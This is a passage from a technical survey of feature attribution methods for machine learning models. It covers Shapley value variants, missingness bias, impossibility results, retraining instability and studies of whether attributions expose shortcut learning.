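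Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a very small example to show how much the choice matters in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are binary, they are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the values of v are:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
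| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. The marginal version draws x₁ from the data regardless of x₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also always 1.

In the marginal version, x₁ contributes 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and x₂ contributes nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

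Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent, which makes the two versions equal. KernelSHAP therefore computes marginal scores. Some researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Janzing and colleagues object to this because they think the marginal version, which was meant as an approximation, is the correct one.

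### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. The contribution of x₂ is therefore the effect on the output of setting x₂ to a value and leaving the other inputs alone. Setting x₂ this way gives no information about x₁, so x₁ should keep its ordinary distribution, as it does in the marginal version. The conditional version also counts the information x₂ carries about x₁. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) makes the same point formally by splitting conditional contributions into direct effects and indirect effects, which account for all of x₂'s score in the example.

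Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's correct score to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores came closer on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. The comparison can't settle the dispute, because for a linear model the marginal version gives exactly that product by definition. Someone who prefers conditional scores would not accept that product as the correct answer.

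Sundararajan and Najmi's practical objections are stronger. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of them. The seven unused measurements still received nonzero conditional scores. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that in a fairness analysis, this could make people think a model is sensitive to a characteristic it doesn't use. The dummy condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to features that never change v, and x₂ can change a conditional v without changing f.

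They found a second problem when they applied the conditional version literally, averaging only over patients with exactly matching values. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. The noise makes every value unique, so any one measurement identifies the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets credit for the entire difference between the patient's prediction and the average, and every feature is first equally often. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

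One argument for conditional scores is that they can reveal proxies. If a model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race but does not use race directly, the marginal score for race is zero and does not reveal the proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects this argument to an older view that a feature's influence includes whatever the other features reveal about it. On this view, it is useful to credit a feature the model does not use. Conditional scores also never require the model's output on impossible combinations of features.

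The conditional version can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a perfect proxy. In the example, a model that returned x₂ and ignored x₁ would get the same conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25, because the two models agree on every input that occurs. The marginal version can distinguish them, but only by running them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. Conditional scores require a model of how all the features relate to each other, and they change when somebody adds a redundant feature to the list. For example, suppose a model outputs A × B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), both features score 0.375. If the list also includes C, an exact copy of B, then A scores 0.417, while B and C score 0.167 each, which together is less than B scored alone. If B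 is a protected attribute and C is an innocuous feature that always matches it, an audit that lists C would give B a lower score than an audit that doesn't, even though the model is effectively the same.

The phrase for this dispute comes from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The questions really are different:

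| Version | Question it answers | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, "true to the model" | How does the output respond to the values fed into the model? | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional, "true to the data" | How much does knowing this feature change the output one would expect? | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Someone checking whether a lender's software uses a particular field needs the marginal version. A medical researcher might prefer the conditional one, since it hardly matters to her which of two equivalent blood tests the model uses. It is a mistake to read a conditional score as proof that the model uses a field, or a marginal score of zero as proof that it uses no proxy for that field.

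Researchers have not agreed on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and uses large pretrained models to estimate it, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is often considered a conditional method, but Kumar and colleagues note that a tree stores no information about features it doesn't split on. If the model in the example were a tree that split only on x₁, path-dependent TreeSHAP would give x₂ a score of zero, although x₂'s conditional score is 0.25.

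### Inputs unlike any in training

The marginal version also has a problem, because it combines values from different data points and the result may be an input that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Drawing a new value for the third feature almost always breaks that relationship. The model learned nothing about such inputs in training, so its outputs on them are more or less accidental, yet they are used to calculate the scores. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates when given real applicants but not when given artificial ones.

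Blacking out parts of a photograph produces an image unlike those in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting distortion "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out small square patches of photographs, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a picture full of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had little to do with what remained.

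They then ran LIME with eight different replacement colours and compared the features it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. An auditor who replaced superpixels with grey could therefore attribute the prediction to a different part of the image than an auditor who used black.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the analyst can leave some patches out instead of painting over them. In these experiments, a small vision transformer with patches left out mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out also helped. But retraining produces a different model, and an attribution for the new model may miss a defect in the old one.

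### Measuring and correcting the bias

Two recent methods adjust a model's outputs without changing the model. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, focus on confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They measured calibration error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. ResNet-50's error reached 0.42 at the worst level of blacking out, about the same as that of a model that chooses between two classes with 90% confidence and is right 54% of the time.

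Their correction, ReCalX, makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme depending on the share of features removed, but never changes which class comes first. ReCalX reduced ResNet-50's worst error to 0.013. Ordinary recalibration, which uses only intact images, was unreliable and raised one vision transformer's worst error from 0.26 to 0.31.

Better calibration also improved the explanations, though by less. On a dataset of electricity prices, Decker and colleagues deleted the three features with the highest average Shapley scores and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they chose the features with ReCalX and by 24% when they chose them without it, so the features chosen with ReCalX were more useful. They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence it allows an average squared error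 of 4.9, but two Shapley scores for a probability can't differ by more than 2, so the squared error can't exceed 4 anyway.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) address the drift towards particular classes in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan away from the tumour. Covering almost any patch lowers the predicted probability of a tumour, so an attribution method can score patches of irrelevant tissue as evidence for one.

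They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without removal:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies after removal ‖ class frequencies before removal)

D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model classifies 50% of intact scans as healthy but 80% of masked ones, the bias is about 0.19.

Their correction, MCal, replaces the model's list of raw class scores, z, with Wz + b before the scores are converted into probabilities. MCal learns only the matrix W and the vector b, which together contain 20 numbers for four classes. It fits them on pairs of intact and masked inputs, to make the corrected output on the masked input match the model's own prediction on the intact one. This fitting problem has no misleading local optima, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point. The best version uses a separate correction for each share of features removed.

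Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. The bias on two of them was:

| Approach | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer table |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Different replacement values | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Built-in handling of missing features | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

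Built-in handling helped much less on the chest X-rays than the results of Jain and colleagues suggest, and it doubled the bias on the breast cancer table. Retraining still did better than MCal on brain scans. It also usually did better when MCal used one correction for all levels of removal, so part of MCal's advantage comes from using several corrections.

On the brain scans, correction also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings. The highest-ranked features better preserved the original prediction on their own.

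Sridhar and colleagues' formula counts any change in class frequencies as bias, even though a good model should diagnose fewer tumours if removal hides some of them. MCal's training has the same weakness, since its target is always the prediction on the intact input. The drift they describe is real, because it persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Still, a bias close to zero may partly reflect a correction that restores the usual share of tumour diagnoses whether or not the evidence is still visible.

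MCal also needs the raw class scores, which some companies don't provide. The attribution also describes the corrected model rather than the one used on patients. If real scans arrive with parts missing, the drift towards "healthy" is a dangerous defect in the model, and an auditor who looked only at corrected outputs would miss it.

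## What a score does and does not imply about the model

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, even without sampling noise or missingness bias, it is unsafe to infer from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores how a model's output would respond if a feature changed. An analyst cannot safely conclude that the output would move if a feature with a large score changed, or that it would stay the same if a feature with a score near zero changed. They give a published example of this inference from medicine, in which researchers studying clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival.

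### Scores as evidence in a hypothesis test

Inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores can be treated as a hypothesis test. An analyst wants to know what the model does when feature j moves anywhere within a distance δ of its current value while the other features stay fixed. The analyst sees only the scores and has to choose between two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁, using any rule, including a randomized one. For example, the output might stay flat (g₀) or rise with the feature (g₁).

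Specificity is the probability of choosing g₀ when the model behaves like g₀, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing g₁ when it behaves like g₁. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest probability over all models with that behaviour. An analyst who ignores the scores and picks g₁ 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Guessing always gives a sum of 1, and the theorem is that no rule based on the scores can beat it:

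specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This holds for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, such as marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight on values of feature j outside the window from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, as a training set almost always does. The model class must be rich enough to include functions that behave like g₀ or g₁ inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks easily meet this second condition when g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear.

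### The same score for different behaviour

A model with one feature, t, is enough to show why the theorem is true. Suppose the input is t = 0, the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the window extends 0.2 on either side of zero. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 0 minus the average output over the baseline.

| Model within 0.2 of zero | Model beyond 0.2 | Average output | Score |
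|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | Keeps rising | 0 | 0 |
| Falls with slope 1 | Keeps falling | 0 | 0 |
| Flat at 0 | Stays flat | 0 | 0 |
| Flat at 0 | Falls with slope 1 on both sides | −0.32 | 0.32 |

The model f(t) = t scores 0, even though its output changes with the feature everywhere. The model whose output falls only beyond 0.2 scores 0.32, even though small changes to the feature don't affect its output.

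Subtracting k · max(|t| − 0.2, 0) from any model leaves it unchanged inside the window and raises the score by 0.32k, so a suitable k gives any local behaviour any score. If one model behaves like g₀ and another like g₁, and both are adjusted to score 0, an analyst's rule based on the score cannot distinguish them. If the rule picks g₁ with probability p when the score is 0, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. By linearity, the construction also works for models with many features.

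So a loan model may still use neighbourhood when its score is zero, and earning more may not help an applicant even when the score for income is positive. The plain gradient is correct for all four models in the table. It is reliable for small enough changes to the input, but saturation can make it misleading for larger ones.

### Ordinary models and worst cases

Bilodeau and colleagues use an average-case result and experiments to answer the objection that a worst case proves little about the models people actually train. In the worst case, one contrived model for each behaviour is enough to defeat a rule. Statisticians hold their own tests to this standard, but a bank's model is produced by training rather than constructed for a proof.

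The average-case analysis uses models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the baselines it uses, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the slope at x = 1 is +1, so increasing the feature raises the output, but the score is −0.64. When a is drawn at random, the signs disagree about 31% of the time with this baseline.

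An analyst who knew that the model belonged to this family could recover the entire model from the score, because the score equals 0.36a − 1 and a determines the model. The sign of the score misleads only analysts who don't know the model's family.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This showed them whether raising the feature gave a better output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried 40 cut-offs on the attribution scores to see how well the scores predicted these results.

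SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases, and nothing indicated in advance when they would work. On images, every method performed close to chance.

The image results are weaker evidence than they seem because each question concerned a single pixel, and slightly changing one pixel hardly affects a classifier. A hospital tag covers many pixels, so tests with planted shortcuts better indicate whether attributions would find such a tag. The results on tabular data are stronger evidence, because a loan applicant would ask about small changes to one field.

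Günther and colleagues show that how much an explanation reveals depends on what the analyst knows about the model. By their minimum standard, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. Marginal SHAP meets this standard for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. If the features are continuous, so that no two applicants share an exact value, a deep enough tree can produce any predictions for a finite list of other applicants without changing that average or those outputs.

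Even when a model simply adds up a separate function for each feature, a SHAP score at one input does not by itself show how the model behaves at nearby inputs. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score is its function's value at the input minus that function's average. Learning that $15,000 of debt contributes 0.12 less than average gives no information about $14,000 of debt unless the analyst also knows that the function cannot change abruptly. Gradients likewise become informative about nearby inputs once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

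Anyone who dismisses the impossibility theorem as a worst case therefore needs evidence that the model is simple or smooth.

### When the right advice changes direction

Recourse means finding a change that would reverse a decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in 2022 that attribution methods whose scores change continuously, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail at this. Bilodeau and colleagues explain that the failures occur where the right direction of change switches.

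Suppose a lender accepts people who work fewer than 20 hours a week, under a scheme for part-timers, or more than 40. The smallest change that would get someone a loan is to work more if they work 31 hours and less if they work 29. A method that gives both people the right advice must have a positive score at 31 and a negative one at 29. If the scores change continuously, they pass through zero somewhere in between, where the method recommends no change even though the applicant needs one. A method can avoid this only if its scores jump, so that two almost identical applicants get opposite advice.

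The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is broader in one respect, since it applies at any input and not only near such a switch.

### Querying the model directly

All these questions are about outputs, so a counterfactual test can answer them directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for one feature: pick n values at random within a range of width δ, run the model on each, and flag the feature if the output ever moves. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. The probability of catching a model that does respond is:

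sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change. A limit on this rate rules out very thin spikes. If the output changes by ε at some point, it must also change at every point within ε/L of it, so a random query can detect the change without landing on that exact point.

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% threshold in the output, each query has a 40% chance of hitting the target. Five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

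The formula does not cover the case where the output peaks at the edge of the range. Half of the target then lies outside the range, and five queries catch the response only 67% of the time. Eleven queries raise this above 90%. Spacing the queries deliberately works better. With these numbers, testing changes of 1.8%, 3.3% and 4.8% is certain to reveal a response anywhere in the range.

The bigger difficulty is that analysts rarely know L for a neural network. If L is 10 instead of 1, the formula gives a sensitivity of only about 18% for five queries, and reaching 90% takes 57 queries.

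The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together for the model to respond. The chance of a hit falls from 40% to 0.4 raised to the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, that is about one in 10,000, and the analyst needs more than 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of at least one hit. For twenty pixels, the analyst needs about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case.

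But that is the computation needed to search through every possible change. An auditor testing one particular change, such as painting over the hospital tag or replacing "east" with "west", needs only one extra query per input.

### Features that logic shows to be irrelevant

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) objects to Shapley values on different grounds, by comparing the scores with what follows logically from the model. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. Logic-based explanations report these minimal sufficient sets. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them and irrelevant if it belongs to none. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the output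 or to change it.

In the loan model, the refused applicant's income and debt together lower the estimate to 0.48, which guarantees refusal wherever the applicant lives. No other minimal set of features guarantees refusal, so neighbourhood is irrelevant to the decision.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has four yes-or-no features. It could describe a bank's model that sends an application to manual review if it arrived online with exactly two of the three required documents. An online application with all three documents avoids review. Whether it arrived online is irrelevant, because the model never sends a complete application to review.

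To compute the Shapley value of "online", treat all 16 combinations of features as equally likely. The table shows the probability of a review when some of the documents are known to be attached and the others are uncertain:

| Documents known to be attached | Channel unknown | Known to be online | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
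| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four changes have equal weight, so the score for "online" is their average, 0.17. Each document scores −0.12, which leaves "online", the one irrelevant feature, with the largest score.

The score of 0.17 is calculated correctly. Arriving online does make a review more likely across all possible applications, and the score reflects that. But it misleads someone who wants to know why this particular application avoided review. It could be the more useful number for an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats online applicants in general.

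*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses two other objections, that there are other definitions of Shapley values and that the examples are too small to represent real classifiers. Choosing another standard definition doesn't fix the problem in this example. With a paper application without documents as the single baseline, "online" scores 0.25 and each document scores −0.08.

Later work only partly answers the objection about size. Huang and Marques-Silva first found their cases by searching through functions of up to four features. They later proved that for any number of features from four up, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar cases among models with continuous inputs and outputs.

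The proof does not establish how often irrelevant features get nonzero scores. With four features, it guarantees that some irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score for at least 249 of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions (0.4%), and this guaranteed share shrinks as the number of features grows. The bound is loose, so the true share could be much higher.

### Corrected Shapley scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem entirely to v(S), the value assigned to each set of features, and not to Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed changing it. The corrected version no longer averages outputs:

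v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, otherwise 0

In the review example, each document now scores 1/3 and "online" scores 0. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

After the correction, income and debt each score 1/2 for the refused loan applicant, and neighbourhood scores 0. The scores no longer show how much a feature moved the estimate or in which direction. They also don't reveal the model's deduction for living in the east, because it did not decide this case. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would have to find an applicant whose outcome depended on that deduction.

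Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with those of the standard SHAP software on eleven datasets. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on iris, a small set of flower measurements, but between 0.3 and 0.4 on census records used to predict income, and zero on images of handwritten digits.

For complex models, the software checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so it may count a set of features as sufficient just because the sample contains no counterexample. The low agreement between the two kinds of score shows that they measure different things, but not that the corrected ranking is right.

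### Rankings that change after retraining

Retraining a model can change its attribution scores even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in a lender's data. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions for everyone in the data. But with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 2 in the second, and 1 and 1 in the third. The random seed alone may determine which of these models training produces.

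Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about global rankings, such as those based on the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. They want a ranking to be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores add up.

If one training run produces a model that relies more on x₁ and another produces a model that relies more on x₂, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. Since a stable ranking must be the same for both models, no ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features tied.

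The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training can produce both models. This is reasonable when the features are interchangeable in the data, since any accident that favours x₁ in one run could equally favour x₂ in another.

How unevenly an individual model divides importance between two correlated features depends on the model's type. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The feature that the first tree happens to use absorbs much of the signal the two features share. Caraker and colleagues derive an importance ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features, from assumptions about how the trees divide up their splits. The ratio is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 for 0.9, though they found that real models need a correction that makes it smaller. In a random forest, which trains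 its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable attributions in 68% of them. The survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold, so it treats 68% as a lower bound. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't mean that 68% of feature pairs swap places. Each of two features has an even chance of ranking above the other only when they are equally useful, and in real data one often predicts somewhat better.

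Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model in which either annual income or debt-to-income ratio can rank first. A lender that explained refusals by the top-ranked feature might change its stated reason after retraining the model on the same data.

### Averaging over many models

Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models with different seeds and average their feature importances. They report that with at least 25 models, rankings flip less than 1% of the time. They also give a formula for the minimum number of models needed to separate two features:

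M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

Δ is the average gap between the two importances, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If Δ is half of σ, the formula requires 11 models. If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so DASH reports a tie.

Importance scores averaged over training runs describe the training procedure rather than the model the bank uses, so an auditor of that model needs the scores for that model. Suppose x₂ is neighbourhood, half of the training runs produce the model 2x₁, and the other half produce 2x₂. Both features then have an average importance of 1. If the bank has deployed 2x₂, neighbourhood has an importance of 2 in its model and x₁ has an importance of 0.

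Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are provably unreliable when features are correlated, because the verdict depends on the training seed. This is a serious problem if the audit is meant to cover a lender's future models, or if the auditor trains a replica because the real model is unavailable. It is less serious for one fixed model. Marginal SHAP can correctly show that the model 2x₂ relies on neighbourhood, but the finding may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

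A marginal score of zero for neighbourhood is less reassuring than it seems, because 2x₁ gets that score but makes the same decisions as 2x₂. Conditional SHAP would stop the ranking from flipping, but only because it gives such models the same scores. Comparing loan approvals between groups gives the same result whichever of these models the bank uses, because they all approve the same people.

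## Whether attributions find shortcuts

Much of the reputation of attribution methods comes from a few cases in which they exposed a model's reliance on a shortcut. In most of these cases, researchers also changed the suspected cue and observed the output, so the heatmap was not the only evidence. When researchers later planted shortcuts to test whether attributions would reveal them, the results were much less encouraging.

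### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether LIME would help people notice the fault. They used 20 photographs to train it to tell wolves from huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of how the animal looked.

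They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs again with LIME explanations, and answered a second time:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
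|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but almost half of the students had already suspected the snow from ten predictions alone. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from the second look.

A more persuasive experiment of theirs used two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contain giveaways such as authors' names, and the other on a cleaned version. The first was more accurate on ordinary test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations for a handful of posts mostly picked the second. They had two advantages that auditors often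 lack: they could compare two models side by side, and they needed no expertise to see that an author's name is a poor clue to a post's topic.

### A watermark in photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They examined an image classifier built with Fisher vectors, a technique older than today's neural networks. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. When the classifier was given a photograph of a horse, the LRP heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

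Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task served as a control. Its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output. However, the difference between the two heatmaps may come partly from how LRP was applied, because the paper's supplement lists different LRP rules for Fisher vectors and neural networks.

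Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow. It also can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, because the next image might be the one with the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class and sorts the heatmaps into clusters of similar ones, so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each cluster. For horses it found four:

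- a horse and its rider;
- the source tag in upright photographs;
- the source tag in wide photographs;
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had passed a manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. Nobody had thought to test for the tag or the padding, which makes these two of the best examples of attributions leading to a discovery.

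### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two collections perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

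The models first showed a problem when tested on X-rays from other hospitals, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Saliency maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted laterality markers (letters that label the left or right side of the body), arrows from published figures, and the edges of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues checked these suspicions in two ways. First, they trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the borders. Second, the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays, which moved the models' predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving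 the collarbones towards the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The saliency maps were useful for deciding what to swap, but only the swaps showed that the models relied on the markers. Testing at other hospitals would not have been enough either, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, if more men than women in the data are infected, a model can guess the patient's sex from the X-ray and use it to predict infection.

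### Shortcuts inherited from pretrained models

Developers often build a classifier on top of a pretrained model, which converts each image into a list of numbers called a representation. If the representation emphasises a shortcut, every classifier that uses it may rely on that shortcut. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts by explaining why a pretrained model represents two images as similar.

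Their method, BiLRP, starts from the similarity score, which multiplies each number Φ_k in one image's representation by the corresponding number in the other's and adds up the products. It applies LRP to both numbers and combines the results:

R_ij = Σ_k LRP_i(Φ_k(x)) · LRP_j(Φ_k(x′))

R_ij is the contribution to the similarity from patch i of the first image together with patch j of the second.

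For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity computed by PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, to writing that appeared on both images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19 from the more varied of its two data sources. That error rate is consistent with a reliance on writing, though it is based on only 25 images.

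An experiment with photographs of trucks was a more direct test. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general-purpose model, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photographs, while two other pretrained models matched them by the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues then put the logo on every test image, so that it no longer gave away the type of truck:

| Pretrained model | Source of similarity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, logo on all |
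|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | Truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Only CLIP's accuracy fell by more than a fraction of a percentage point, so the attributions had correctly singled out the one model of the three that the logo would mislead. Removing the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy with the logo to 85.0%.

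### Planting the shortcut

Published successes show that attributions can expose a shortcut, but not how often they miss one or indicate one that isn't there. Measuring this requires models with known defects. Adebayo and colleagues made such models by adding a cue to all the training images of one class, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor trigger. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

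To test whether a model had learned the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class. They called the model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then computed maps with four gradient-based methods and measured how similar the maps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and more than 0.75 high. Some comparisons used an ideal map that highlights nothing except the cue. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

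| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal measure: spurious model and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False-alarm measure: spurious and normal model, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False-alarm variant: normal model and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cause-for-concern measure: spurious and normal model, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

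In the top row, all four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, which helps someone who already suspects the tag. But they also tended to highlight it when the model did not rely on it. The problem was worse on the dog photographs, where the plain gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of spurious models did (0.71), so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it.

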